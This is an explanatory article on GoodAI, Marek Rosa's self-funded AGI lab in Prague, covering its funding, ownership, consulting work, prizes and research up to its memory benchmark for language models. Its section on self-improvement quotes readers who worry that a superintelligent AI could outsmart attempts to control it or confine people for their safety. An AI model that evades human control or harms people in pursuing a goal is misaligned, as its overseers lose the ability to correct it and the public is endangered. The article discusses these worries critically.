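# GoodAI: Marek Rosa's self-funded AGI lab in Prague

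## How did a game developer come to found an AGI lab?

GoodAI is an artificial intelligence company in Prague. Marek Rosa, a Slovak programmer and video game developer, started it in January 2014 as a research project inside his game studio, Keen Software House, and announced it as a separate company in July 2015. He wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. He paid for the work with $10 million that he described as his own money. According to GoodAI's own history, its later projects include a prize contest for AGI research, agents built on large language models, a game with AI-driven characters and a swarm of drones. Most of the record of its first two years comes from Rosa's blog posts and interviews, and the journalists who covered the launch largely repeated what he had written.

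### Rosa and Keen Software House

Rosa traces the idea to his teens. In a 2015 interview with The Next Web, *Meet the man searching for an A.I. that will solve everything*, he said he got his first computer at about fourteen and took an interest in robotics, AI, virtual reality and game programming. He came to think that a universal intelligence could solve every other problem for people. He started with games because they already had a market, while the market for AI was immature twenty years before the interview.

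Rosa gives a different emphasis in the biography on his blog, where he writes that he started Keen Software House to make games that existed only in his head, and that GoodAI followed once Space Engineers had succeeded. Both motives may be real. But when he told The Next Web in September 2015 about games as a way to pay for AI, he was promoting and recruiting for a new lab, and he may have made his career sound more planned than it was.

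Rosa worked as a programmer and wrote games and game engines in his spare time until volunteers joined him and the group became a company, according to *Keen Software House*, a profile on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle. This gradual start may be why sources disagree on the founding year. PocketGamer.biz gives 2010, the usual date, while *Keen Software House a. s*, an entry in the games database MobyGames, gives 2007. The first games MobyGames credits to the studio, Miner Wars Arena and Miner Wars 2081, came out in 2012.

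Keen made its fortune from Space Engineers, a sandbox game in which players build spacecraft and stations piece by piece and fly them. The studio put it on sale on 23 October 2013 in "early access", which lets customers buy and play a game while it is still being developed. It sold a million copies in about a year. The Next Web reported that by September 2015 it and its sister title, Medieval Engineers, had together sold about 1.7 million, and Rosa (2022) later put sales of Space Engineers alone at four million. Rosa set up his AI team within about three months of the game's release, so he made that commitment based on early sales, well before the game had sold a million copies.

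### General AI and narrow AI

The AI systems that worked in 2014 were narrow, meaning that each did one task, or a small family of tasks, that its designers chose in advance. The chess computer Deep Blue could beat a world champion but do nothing else. A general system would learn new tasks as they came, and The Next Web described the idea as software that can teach itself any kind of task from raw data alone. Rosa wanted an AI as smart, adaptable and able to learn as a human being, which is a somewhat less demanding goal because human beings need teachers.

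His first written account of the project, *Introducing our general artificial intelligence project with my personal $10M investment* (2015), sketched how such a system might work. Rosa imagined an "artificial brain" that takes in data from sensors and sends commands to motors or software. It starts with a few innate reflexes and almost no knowledge, and acts more or less at random. It learns patterns over time in what it senses, what it does and what follows, and uses them to build a model of its surroundings and its own body, layer by layer. A positive or negative reward signal provides motivation, leading the brain to favour behaviour it predicts will bring reward. Rosa thought this was close to ordinary machine learning, which also looks for patterns, with behaviour and motivation added.

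Rosa accepted that a general AI would need some specialised modules, such as those for recognising images, because his engineers did not have the millions of years that evolution had taken to find a general principle. In September 2015 he told The Next Web that the lab still had several narrow solutions and hoped to replace them with more universal ones as it learned.

### From a team in the studio to a separate company

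The project began in January 2014 with two developers. It stayed out of public view for more than a year, until the team gave a talk at the Czech Technical University in Prague in March 2015. Rosa followed with a blog post on 8 April. By then the team had 15 computer scientists and engineers, and he planned to expand it to at least 30. He was also considering offices elsewhere in Europe for people who would not move to Prague. He put human-level intelligence "10+ years" away and set nearer goals for the next one to three years.

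Rosa wanted GoodAI's researchers to copy the rapid cycles of his game teams by thinking of an idea, implementing and testing it quickly, and then deciding whether it deserved more work. The researchers alternated between about a month on topics they each chose and two months of work towards a measurable milestone.

The April post also announced a plan to move the project into a company of its own, because Rosa thought business partners might find it confusing to deal with a game developer about AI. On 7 July 2015, in *Announcing GoodAI*, he presented the new firm as a sister company of Keen Software House, with himself as chief executive of both. A source other than Rosa, the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, lists the same date for the creation of the public code repository for Brain Simulator, the lab's tool for designing AI systems. Later that month, in *GoodAI is heading to AGI-15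 conference*, Rosa announced a $10,000 donation to a meeting of AGI researchers, where his staff would also teach a tutorial. By September the lab had nearly 30 staff.

Sources give either 2014 or 2015 as GoodAI's founding year. GoodAI uses 2014 and marks January of that year, when the team started inside the studio, as its "inception". Others count from the public launch. The business directory DesignRush gives both years in its profile *GoodAI*, with 2015 in the founding-year field and 2014 in the description below it.

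GoodAI's legal founding date is unclear. "GoodAI" is a trading name, and GoodAI's *Privacy Policy* (2018) lists two limited-liability companies, AGI Research s.r.o. and GoodAI Applied s.r.o., alongside Keen Software House a.s. and KeenSWH LTD. Neither Rosa's announcements nor GoodAI's history gives a registration date for either AI company. July 2015 is therefore the date of an announcement, and the companies may have been incorporated before or after it. Registration dates in this group are also a poor guide to when work started. *Keen Software House S.R.O. (Czech Republic)*, from the company-data service EMIS, gives 27 July 2016 as the incorporation date of today's Keen Software House s.r.o., almost three years after Space Engineers went on sale.

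Although the lab and the game studio were separate companies, Rosa planned to build the lab's tools into Space Engineers and Medieval Engineers. Players could then design a brain, put it into a character such as a peasant, and train it by reward, punishment or example. They would get livelier characters, and the researchers would get, in his words, "access to millions of new teachers". A game also suited the early stages of learning because an AI's mistakes there cost no money and hurt nobody. Unlike a university group, Rosa already had a large audience of technically minded players in a simulated world that his own programmers controlled.

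### The argument from self-improvement

Rosa called AI the most important project anyone could undertake. His case, as he made it in April 2015 and again in July, runs in four steps:

1. Build a computer with the cognitive ability of a smart human.
2. Ask it to improve its own hardware and software and so produce a more advanced version.
3. Repeat the process. Progress will be exponential, and within a very short time the machine's abilities may be a million times greater than ours.
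4. Put that machine to work on everything else people want, such as curing diseases, ending death, gathering clean energy, travelling in space and discovering natural laws too complex for human minds.

The first machine of this kind would be the "final invention", since it could make all later inventions. The British mathematician I. J. Good published a version of this idea in 1965. Rosa also made a financial argument that if capability grows exponentially, a dollar invested in an AI company could become worth millions of times more, though he added that money was not the only motive.

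The argument depends on several premises that Rosa did not defend at length. One is that people can build a human-level machine, and another is that a lab of 15 or 30 people has some real chance of building one or helping to. A third is that a machine as intelligent as one smart person could redesign itself. Most smart people cannot design a better computer, and those who can do so work in large teams with access to factories. Copies of the machine might form such a team, and Rosa did speak of cloning and scaling up intelligence, but manufacturing new hardware would still take time.

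The third step matters more. If every redesign doubled the machine's ability, twenty rounds would multiply it by about a million. If instead the first redesign added 100 per cent, the second 50 per cent, the third 25 per cent, and so on, ability would level off at a little under five times the starting point. Rosa's conclusion holds only if gains do not shrink in this way and rounds do not grow much longer as the easy improvements run out. He asserted that progress would be exponential but gave no evidence about how much each round would add.

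The fourth step depends on intelligence being the main thing missing. That is plausible for a proof or a piece of software, but a cure for a disease also needs trials in patients, and a mine on an asteroid also needs rockets.

Rosa wrote that the machine would solve humanity's problems "if we control it safely", and readers questioned that condition in the comments under the April post. One asked what guarantee there was that a far more intelligent system would not outsmart every attempt to control it. Another replied that an AI would find kindness to humans the easier way to reach its goals, and Rosa agreed: "Cooperating always outruns competitiveness." A third objected that competition had driven evolution and most human inventions. Rosa's point about cooperation concerned hostile machines. It did not address another worry raised in the thread, that a machine might pursue a well-meant goal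 too literally and lock people up to keep them safe.

### Reception in 2015

The trade press was friendly but added little information. MCV's *Space Engineers studio Keen launches AI firm GoodAI* repeated Rosa's words. Williams expected "exciting advancements" in *Space Engineers Dev Working on Advanced AI. Seriously*, written for the technology site Wccftech. Wawro (2015) found the venture "especially intriguing" in *With $10M invested, Space Engineers dev launches its own AI firm*, on the industry site Game Developer, because it had already released a prototype that people could try.

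The British games site Rock Paper Shotgun mocked GoodAI. Its report, *You Wot?*, asked "Bit late for an April Fool, isn't it?", placed GoodAI in a long line of inflated claims about artificial brains in video games, and suggested that the AI might one day manage to finish Keen's Miner Wars MMO. Despite the jokes, the report fairly compared the promise with the evidence for it. Rosa was promising the last thing humans would ever have to invent, and could show Brain Simulator, a program that had learned a simple Pong-style game, and another that could get through a maze.

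Game developers argued about it on the forum of Make Games SA, in a thread headed *True Artifical Intelligence" (sic) "coming to Space Engineers".... Really*, after a headline in the games magazine Polygon. The developer who opened the thread doubted that an ordinary desktop computer could run more than a very limited general AI, and suspected that Rosa wanted publicity or more funding. Another thought Rosa's main qualifications were his money and his passion, and called both useful. A third guessed that he wanted to attract potential hires, which fits the hiring plans in the April post.

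Some customers were angry. Under the July announcement, players asked where the next Space Engineers update was, and one who had paid for the unfinished game predicted that Keen would abandon it now that it had money for AI. Rosa had tried to prevent this reaction in April by writing that the AI work would not harm the games, though he admitted that he was giving AI slightly more of his time. The prediction proved wrong. In a 2024 interview, *Games Might Filter Out the Need to Try Everything in Real Life* (Kabát, 2024), Rosa said that the game still had an active community, and his studio was showing the engine for a sequel.

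Rosa was not the only game developer to found an AGI lab. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the London lab DeepMind, had also made games (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the month in which Rosa's two developers started work. DeepMind was already far ahead on the kind of test that GoodAI chose. In early 2015, its researchers reported in *Nature* that a single system had learned 49 Atari games, including Pong and Breakout, from the pixels on the screen, without engineering specific to any one game. The developer who opened the forum thread made the same comparison, pointing to Google's game-playing systems and the large computing clusters behind them. In December 2015, five months after Rosa's announcement, OpenAI launched in San Francisco with $1 billion in pledges, a hundred times what Rosa had put up.

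## Who paid for GoodAI, who owned it, and how did its funding change?

Every account of GoodAI's $10 million goes back to Rosa, and his description of it changed within sixteen months. In April 2015 he wrote that he was funding the project with $10 million of his own money and would add more if needed. In July he said he had made the investment "about a year and a half ago", or around January 2014. In August 2016 he wrote in *GoodAI One Year Later* (Rosa, 2016) that he had put in $10 million at the start and had "continuously added funding since then". He was also prepared to raise his contribution so that the lab would always have a reserve of at least $10 million.

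These versions imply different totals. In April 2015 the $10 million seemed to be a budget that the lab was spending. By August 2016 it was the first instalment, and Rosa did not say how much he had added. If he kept $10 million in reserve on top of what the team had already spent, his total was well above the figure that GoodAI still uses to describe its founding.

### Did Rosa pay the $10 million at once?

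Rosa probably did not put in the whole $10 million when the project began in January 2014. If Keen Software House kept $10 from each copy of Space Engineers after tax and the online store's share, it needed to sell a million copies to collect $10 million, and it had sold far fewer by then. Rosa may have had other money, but he says the game's success put him in a position to start. A team of two developers also could not have used that much money at the time. Most likely he committed the $10 million early and paid it in as the game sold and the team grew.

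It is also unclear what "my own money" meant during the first eighteen months, when the AI team worked inside Keen. Rosa may have taken profits out of the studio and paid for the team himself, or the studio may have paid the salaries at his direction. The difference matters because Keen had at least one other shareholder in its early days, the Slovak investor Milan Hošek, and anything the studio spent directly would have been partly Hošek's money.

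GoodAI started in 2014 and was still building drones in 2025, so it almost certainly needed more than the original $10 million, unless it became much smaller or found other income. Spread over ten years and 30 staff, $10 million comes to about $33,000 per person a year, which has to cover rent, computers and payroll taxes as well as pay. At $60,000 per person a year, 30 people would use up the whole sum in about five and a half years. The headcount is uncertain, since Rosa wrote of 30 researchers in August 2016, while GoodAI gives 20 researchers, scientists and programmers for the same month. Even with 20 people, the money would provide only $50,000 per person a year over ten years.

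### The players' complaint

Rosa made his fortune selling games, and some of the people who had bought them objected to how he used it. One reader of the April 2015 post warned that advanced AI would serve its wealthy owners and leave most people with no place in the economy. Rosa agreed, and said this was why non-millionaires should be able to invest in AI companies. Another reader replied that they had already invested: "where did u get the 10 mil from? u got it from us".

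Rosa did not answer that comment. He had, however, assured readers in the post that the games would not suffer, writing that the game teams had more money than they could spend in years.

People who buy a game have no claim on the studio's profits, so Rosa was free to spend his share on AI. But early access customers pay partly for future development, which Keen delivered for Space Engineers. Rosa (2019) wrote in *Year 2018 in review, plans for 2019* that the studio had put out more than 200 releases by the end of 2018. The game left early access in February 2019.

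Buyers of Medieval Engineers have a better case. The game had sold 400,000 copies by the end of 2018, but a year later Keen was putting all its development time into Space Engineers. Rosa (2020), in *Review of 2019 & Plans for 2020*, explained that the studio did not want to spread "limited resources" over several projects. This is hard to reconcile with the 2015 claim that the teams had more money than they could spend, unless he meant that Keen was short of people. He did not mention AI as a reason, and no published accounts show money moving from Medieval Engineers to the lab.

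### Ownership

Rosa called GoodAI a sister company of Keen. Sister companies usually have the same owner, though each can have different minority shareholders. A subsidiary would have belonged to Keen, and so indirectly to all of Keen's shareholders. The Next Web called Rosa the owner of GoodAI in 2015, and MCV's *Keen Software CEO invests $10m in new AI firm* reported that he had put up the money to form it. Both relied on Rosa's public statements.

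The Czech commercial register would provide better evidence, because limited-liability companies must list their owners and file their annual accounts there. The filings for AGI Research s.r.o. and GoodAI Applied s.r.o., the two AI companies in GoodAI's privacy policy, would show whether Rosa held every share. They would also help to show whether the money he "invested" bought shares or was a loan to be repaid. Rosa's posts do not say which.

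There is little public financial data on the games business. EMIS reports that sales at today's Keen Software House s.r.o. rose by 30 per cent in 2024 while net profit fell by 18 per cent, but it doesn't give the amounts. It also reports that the net profit margin, the share of sales left as profit, fell by 9.5 per cent. That fits the other two figures only if it means percentage points, in which case the margin fell from about 26 per cent to about 16. The company was therefore still profitable while Rosa was paying for a sequel to Space Engineers and new AI projects. But EMIS classes it mainly as a lessor of real estate, with 25 to 49 employees, so its accounts may cover only part of the games business.

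Companies House's *Company Overview for KEEN SWH LTD. (08787643)* lists a UK-registered software developer with a similar name, incorporated on 22 November 2013, a month after Space Engineers went on sale, and dissolved on 26 May 2026. It is probably the KeenSWH LTD in GoodAI's privacy policy, though the overview names no owner and the match rests on the name. Its dissolution is not evidence about the finances of the Czech companies.

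### AI Assets Ltd and the Panama Papers

In April 2016 Rosa's name appeared in the Panama Papers, a leak of 11.5 million documents from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. The Czech Centre for Investigative Journalism found about 115 names with links to Slovakia. Hošek, Rosa and Ivana Rosová were among them, in connection with AI Assets Ltd, a Seychelles company, according to *115 Names on Slovak List of Panama Papers, Mostly Foreigners*, a report by the Slovak news agency TASR.

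Hošek gave his explanation to the Slovak daily Sme, and The Slovak Spectator, an English-language newspaper, repeated it the next day in *Slovak programmer mentioned in Panama Papers* (2016). He said he had given Rosa €4,000 "in the beginning" and received shares in Keen Software House in return. He also said he did not believe Keen had been founded to launder money and that he had never dealt with Mossack Fonseca's lawyers. The article has no comment from Rosa.

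The Slovak Spectator cautioned that being named in the documents does not show that someone tried to launder illegal income. Entrepreneurs also use offshore companies to simplify investments or reduce tax, which Sme called unethical but not illegal. Neither report says what AI Assets Ltd owned or did, or connects it with GoodAI. Despite its name, there is no good reason to assume that it held the lab's shares.

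Hošek's account explains how he came to own part of Keen, but not why the three of them had a company in the Seychelles. It also qualifies the idea that Rosa built his fortune alone, because Keen had taken outside money, though €4,000 is tiny compared with what the studio later earned.

### The plan to raise outside money

In April 2015 Rosa still planned to supplement his own money with venture capital and equity crowdfunding, in which many small investors buy shares over the internet, though he said neither was urgent. He liked crowdfunding because dividends from an AI company could give people another income if automation replaced all human jobs. A single crowdfunding round could not have come close to achieving this, because a very large number of people would have to own shares that paid enough to live on.

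Rosa also described how GoodAI would earn money. Outside developers would build AI modules in Brain Simulator, the lab's design tool, and businesses would use the resulting "brains" in their robots and software. GoodAI would collect a royalty on every product and share it with the developers. He called this an opportunity worth billions, but admitted that his early systems would be worse than specialised ones and that nobody would pay for an AI that could only play Pong.

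One reader criticised the plan, pointing out that nobody pays to license an idea its inventor has published without legal protection. Another warned that Rosa's public presentation might already have made the idea impossible to patent, especially in Europe. GoodAI released Brain Simulator free for non-commercial use, which allowed it to charge businesses later. In 2019 it filed a patent application for the core of a newer technology. None of Rosa's later reviews mentions income from royalties.

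The share sales did not happen in the first year either. In August 2016 Rosa wrote that GoodAI was "still self-funded", and GoodAI's own history does not mention a venture capital round or a crowdfunding campaign since then. By contrast, John Carmack, the programmer behind Doom, took outside investment for his AGI company, Keen Technologies, which is unrelated to Rosa's game studio, Keen Software House. Keen Technologies raised $20 million in 2022 from investors including Sequoia Capital and the technology executive Nat Friedman, according to Amii, a Canadian AI institute that works with Carmack.

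### Consulting for banks, carmakers and gas companies

GoodAI's first regular customers came through consulting. Rosa announced GoodAI Consulting in August 2016 and said it had started because companies wanted his researchers' expertise. Clients would get preferential access to the core team and its results. GoodAI's history lists the business under August 2016 as GoodAI Applied, the name it used from then on.

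By the end of 2018 GoodAI Applied had ten clients and had delivered more than 30 projects. Rosa reported a significant rise in revenue and a double-digit profit margin, but no amounts. A client brochure from GoodAI describes the work:

- For the consumer lender Home Credit, a chatbot that answered common questions, so that staff did not have to keep repeating the same answers by phone.
- For T-Mobile Czech Republic and Slovak Telekom, a customer service chatbot that could handle Czech and Slovak.
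- For Škoda Auto's DigiLab, a program that classified sounds in cars with over 95 per cent accuracy, which GoodAI built in two months from a small and uneven set of recordings.
- For the gas company innogy, a model that predicted which pipes were likely to leak, and another that sorted incoming documents.
- For Equa bank, a model that predicted which customers would accept a consumer loan.

All of this was narrow AI, although Rosa had written in the post introducing the consulting firm that GoodAI aimed for general AI, not narrow uses. He gave the clients to a separate team while the researchers continued working on general AI. This protected the research from customers' deadlines, but it also meant that the sales were not evidence that the research worked. Home Credit, for example, needed a program that could interpret questions about loans, which a lab that wasn't pursuing AGI could have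 built.

We can only guess how much research these contracts could have paid for. GoodAI claims in its brochure that the document sorter saved innogy thousands of euros a week. If it saved €5,000 a week, it was worth about €260,000 a year to innogy, which is roughly the most the company would sensibly have paid for it. Only the profit could go to research. A 15 per cent margin on sales of $1 million would leave $150,000, enough for between four and five people at $33,000 each. Contracts of this size could support a research team but would not replace a wealthy founder's funding.

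Škoda's DigiLab also became one of the main sponsors of the Human-Level AI Conference, which GoodAI held in Prague in 2018. In 2019 GoodAI Applied set up two more companies: GoodAI Solutions, for manufacturing and energy, and GoodAI Digital, for automated conversation. Rosa did not report profits for either in his review of that year.

The games business was growing faster. Rosa reported that revenue doubled in 2019, the year Space Engineers left early access. He also found an eighteenth-century orangery in Prague with 1,000 square metres of offices to house both companies, and he planned to hire at least ten more AI researchers in 2020. He did not say which company paid for the building. If Keen did, GoodAI may have received part of its support as office space, which the $10 million figure would not include.

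### Prizes and grants

In February 2017 GoodAI launched the General AI Challenge and pledged $5 million in prizes for outside researchers "over coming years". The pledge was equal to half of Rosa's founding investment.

Rosa reported far smaller payments. Six entries shared $15,000 in the 2018 round, on the risks of a race to build AI. That was 0.3 per cent of the $5 million pledge. In January 2019 Rosa said that the next round would open by the end of the month. A year later he was still planning a third round, and described the prize as a free trip to a summer workshop. GoodAI's history lists only the 2017 and 2018 rounds, and the company now counts the Challenge among its past activities. GoodAI kept most of the money unless the 2017 round paid out millions of dollars, which would be odd when the next round paid $15,000.

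GoodAI followed this with a more modest grant programme, which opened in August 2020 with $300,000 for outside projects close to its own research. That October it gave $24,000, or 8 per cent of the fund, to a group at the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU, 2020). The project's leader, Tomáš Mikolov, had earlier led the development of Word2vec, a widely used method for turning words into numbers, and had worked at Google Brain and Facebook. His group was to improve methods of novelty search, which rewards a program for finding something new instead of for getting closer to a fixed goal. The grant was less than the $33,000 that a year of one employee's time would have cost, and it got GoodAI the attention of a researcher it might have struggled to hire.

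GoodAI also received public money through two EU projects, iv4XR and VeriDream. Its history dates their completion to October 2022 but does not give the amount it received. This funding meant that GoodAI was no longer entirely self-funded, but it did not reduce the founder's ownership, because EU research grants pay for agreed work and do not buy shares.

### The search for investors in the drone company

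After 2022, GoodAI looked for income from its own products. One was AI People, a game whose characters run on language models, which would let the lab earn money directly from players instead of through Keen. Another was Prometheus, its autonomous indoor drone project.

Four engineers built the first Prometheus prototypes, two drones and a charging dock, in four months, according to Rosa (2025), in *Prometheus*. That is 16 person-months of work, or about $44,000 at the rate of $33,000 a year, before the cost of parts. Turning the prototypes into a reliable product costs much more, because it requires manufacturing, customer support and many hours of testing in real buildings. In November 2025 Rosa announced that he was moving the project into a new company, GoodAI Swarm Robotics, and advertised for a founding chief executive, whose jobs would include raising a seed round, the first sale of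 shares to outside investors.

In 2026 GoodAI's *Prometheus*, the project's web page, invited investment from seed-stage funds and from funds that focus on defence or dual-use (civilian and military) technology. Neither the page nor Rosa's announcement named an investor. GoodAI was also still looking for fire brigades and industrial firms to try the drones, and said it was not yet hiring at scale. The company planned to sell complete systems first and later license its software to other manufacturers. This resembles its 2015 plan, in which Rosa hoped to license artificial brains.

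The drones are going into a separate company, so Rosa could sell part of that company and keep the rest of GoodAI. Investors would then have a say over the drones but not necessarily over the AGI research. How fully the two can separate depends on who owns the patents and software they share and where the engineers work. Rosa has not published those terms.

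## What research did the money pay for?

Most of GoodAI's research was on how a machine can learn skills one after another, with each new skill reusing earlier ones without erasing them. The lab calls this gradual learning. Its researchers first worked on neural networks that grow, then on agents made of many small communicating units, and from late 2022 on language models with an added memory. More recently they have used language models to control drones.

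### Brain Simulator and the 2015 agents

GoodAI had no settled theory of its own when it released its design tool, Brain Simulator. A year later, Rosa wrote that the team had been exploring various approaches to understand the field better, and that Brain Simulator had focused on fairly standard machine learning algorithms.

The lab's first demonstrations, the program that learned a Pong-style game and the one that got through a maze, were small examples of narrow AI. To test gradual learning, GoodAI would have needed one program that learned both games and did better at the second because it had learned the first.

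In January 2016 the lab began work on a successor, Arnold Simulator, for networks whose structure changes as they learn. An Arnold network consists of many small independent programs that send each other messages. The programs all run in parallel during each time step, and between steps the network can receive data from an environment and act on it.

### Intelligence as search

GoodAI set out its theory in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* in November 2016. The paper treats intelligence as a tool for finding solutions, and a skill as any assumption that narrows the search or points it towards more promising areas. In the paper's example, a newborn who has to get to an airport has almost no chance of finding the right movements by trial and error. If she first learns to crawl, then to walk and open doors, she can combine those skills to make the journey.

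Teaching a task in steps can reduce the number of attempts needed to learn it. Suppose a robot has four possible actions and must find the right sequence of six to leave a room. There are 4⁶, or 4,096, sequences to try. If a teacher first rewards the robot for reaching the door, which takes three actions, and then for opening it, which takes three more, each lesson has only 4³, or 64, possible sequences. The robot stores each solution as a single new action, so it now has six actions and must find the right sequence of two, which gives 36 possibilities. In total, it has to try at most 164 sequences instead of 4,096, and at most 36 in the next room with a similar door.

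The saving depends on the teacher choosing useful lessons, and it shrinks as skills accumulate. A robot with 100 stored skills and its four original actions has 10,816 possible two-step plans, more than it faced at the start. It therefore needs a way to tell which skills suit the problem. The framework lists which skills to transfer, when and how among its unsolved problems. It also includes an objection to its own example, that a child who can walk may never discover that flying would be quicker.

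The School for AI was meant to teach an AI general skills. GoodAI built a simple visual world with simplified physics and a basic language, where the AI would start with a few hard-coded abilities and learn from a teacher's corrections. Later it would take instructions in language and explore by itself. The developers soon found it hard to explain a task to a system that did not yet understand language, so they moved language lessons to an early stage.

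GoodAI applied the principle strictly. It counted even chess as an open problem, because existing programs had solved it in isolation rather than by building on simpler skills. This requirement made the research harder to share, since an outside researcher might need GoodAI's current system to work on the next skill. GoodAI also warned in the framework that close supervision could take more people than the lab could afford. The framework was a research plan that left the mathematical proofs to a later version.

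Other labs were working on the same problem. The framework cites progressive neural networks, a 2016 DeepMind design that adds a new column of units for each task and leaves the earlier columns unchanged. In 2017, GoodAI invited outside researchers to work on gradual learning by making it the subject of the first round of its General AI Challenge.

### Badger

GoodAI published Badger, its most original proposal, in December 2019, and Rosa called it the culmination of five years' work. A Badger agent consists of many small units called experts. They all follow the same learned rule, usually a neural network, but each has its own memory. *BADGER* (Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2019) describes two loops of learning.

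In the inner loop, the agent faces a task. Each expert takes its memory, the messages it has received and any data from outside, and applies the shared rule to them. The result is an updated memory and new messages for the other experts:

(new memory, new messages) = f(old memory, received messages, data; θ)

The numbers θ, which define the rule, stay fixed throughout the task, so anything the agent learns about the task must end up in the experts' memories.

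In the outer loop, the researchers train the rule by running the agent on many tasks, measuring how well it adapts, and adjusting θ to improve this. They hoped to find a rule general enough to need no further training, so that they could enlarge an agent by copying experts. But experts with the same memories and inputs would behave identically, so the researchers had to give them different starting memories, inputs or labels.

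The main test was a guessing game in which an agent with three experts had to find three hidden numbers. After each guess, only one expert received an error signal showing how far off the guess was, so it had to pass that information to the others. The agent learned to do this. When the researchers scored only the last guess, the guesses swung back and forth until they hit the target at step 20. When the researchers rewarded speed, the guesses moved quickly to the target and stayed there.

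The researchers then changed how many numbers the agent had to find. An agent trained on between three and six numbers could still handle up to ten, though less accurately. In a related task, accuracy kept improving as they added experts beyond the number used in training. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of inputs and outputs would need retraining for either change.

The agents were hard to train because they tended to get stuck giving the same answer for every number. The researchers avoided this by starting with an easier version, in which the output labels rarely changed, before making the labels random. This modestly supports gradual learning, because the order of the lessons mattered, but the researchers had to work out that order themselves.

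Rosa and colleagues called the tests "toy-tasks" and thought that the rules they had trained were probably specific to those tasks. They hoped that Badger would carry over to entirely new types of learning problem and eventually improve itself, but tested neither. Researchers whom GoodAI met at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that December wanted to see results on standard benchmarks. Rosa made testing on them a goal for 2020, along with showing that Badger could learn tasks other architectures could not.

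In a 2021 follow-up, *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures*, Guttenberg and Rosa tested whether messages would spread and evolve like ideas in a society. They placed small neural networks on a grid and let them exchange 30-bit messages with their neighbours. When agents could help neighbours reproduce by attending to their messages, the population copied messages accurately and kept inventing new ones. Without this influence, a fixed set of messages took over.

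The agents then took a standard test in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk. The messages neither helped nor hindered learning. One likely reason is that the part of the agent that controlled walking received information from the part that handled messages but sent none back, so the messages could not carry what the walking part had learned. The experiment showed that messages could evolve, but not that this improved an agent's performance on any task.

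GoodAI's last projects before it turned to language models were closer to games. Its history lists the EU projects iv4XR and VeriDream and an open-source spaceship generator under "AI in games".

### Language models with a memory

GoodAI says it turned to large language models in November 2022, when it began fine-tuning them to act as autonomous agents. A language model can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window. The window has a fixed size, so early messages drop out of it during a long conversation. GoodAI's agents store old messages in a database outside the model, which lets them keep learning without retraining.

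*Introducing GoodAI LTM Benchmark* (Castillo, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the agent. It cut the conversation into overlapping pieces and stored each with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a new message arrived, the agent wrote several search queries, found the pieces closest to them in meaning and put those into the prompt in chronological order, with timestamps. These pieces could fill up to half of the prompt. The agent also kept a scratchpad for facts that change, such as the items on a shopping list.

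To compare such agents, the team released the LTM Benchmark in February 2024. A program plays the user in one long conversation that mixes many tasks. It might add toothpaste to a shopping list, tell a joke, change its favourite colour and give directions in a fictional town, then return to each task thousands of words later. To answer correctly, an agent has to find the right messages and work out which are out of date.

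In the first results, GoodAI's agents scored 13 per cent higher than GPT-4 Turbo in the longer conversations, at less than 16 per cent of the cost. The comparison was not quite fair, because some questions asked which joke the user had told a certain time ago, and GoodAI's agents saw timestamps while plain GPT-4 did not. The timestamps can't explain the whole result, since one of GoodAI's two agents failed every joke question in the longer test and still scored higher than the other.

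The team later put every task on the same scale and ran the tests on more models. Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues (2024) presented the results at NeurIPS in *Beyond Prompts*. The table gives some of the scores, out of 11. The last three columns show how far back, in tokens (words or parts of words), the agent had to remember things.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Each task alone | 120,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
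|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with GoodAI memory | 16,384 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200,000 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus with GoodAI memory | 16,384 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,000 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B with GoodAI memory | 8,000 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

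The memory helped most when the conversation no longer fitted into the model's context window. Llama 3, an open model with a small window, failed almost completely without the memory but rivalled much larger systems with it. At 120,000 tokens, where everything still fitted, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude did better without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose window could hold even the longest conversation, had the highest score at both 200,000 and 500,000 tokens. A bigger window was therefore a strong alternative to GoodAI's memory, though it cost more to run.

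GoodAI's memory system also outscored two competitors. With all three using the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, it scored 4.7 at 500,000 tokens, compared with 3.6 for MemoryBank and 2.0 for MemGPT. However, GoodAI also designed the test, and each score is based on only about three repetitions of each task. The full set of runs cost about $7,200 and took 142 hours.

The benchmark's clearest finding was that mixing tasks lowered performance. Llama 3 scored 8.2 out of 11 when given each task separately, but 1.9 out of 10 when the tasks were mixed within 2,000 tokens, which fitted easily into its context window. Testing a model on one question at a time can therefore overstate how well it will handle an ordinary conversation.

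Other researchers have since adopted different tests. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) uses LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which it calls the standard benchmarks for long-term memory. *When Does Memory Help* (2026) describes those two and three newer ones, including BEAM, whose conversations run up to 10 million tokens. The tests in *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) run up to 115 million tokens, 230 times GoodAI's longest span. The paper's comparison table of 14 benchmarks does not include GoodAI's.

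Methods have also improved. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, an agent that stored its past work as files and searched them with a coding assistant answered 72.5 per cent of questions correctly. The best standard system that retrieves stored passages, as GoodAI's memory does, reached 48.5 per cent. GoodAI chose an important problem early, but its 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest.

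### AI People

GoodAI used its memory research in two products: Charlie Mnemonic, a personal assistant with long-term memory that it released as open-source software in March 2024, and AI People, a game whose characters remember what happens to them. Rosa's plans for 2020, which predate the lab's language models, already included an experimental game with adaptable AI characters, whose technology he might later bring to Space Engineers.

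GoodAI still describes AI People as a game in development, and Rosa lists it among his current projects. Neither gives a date for a finished version or says how many people have played it. In November 2025, readers asked Rosa about intelligent characters in the new Space Engineers. He replied that work on them would start soon and that the studio had prototypes from two or three years earlier.

### Prometheus

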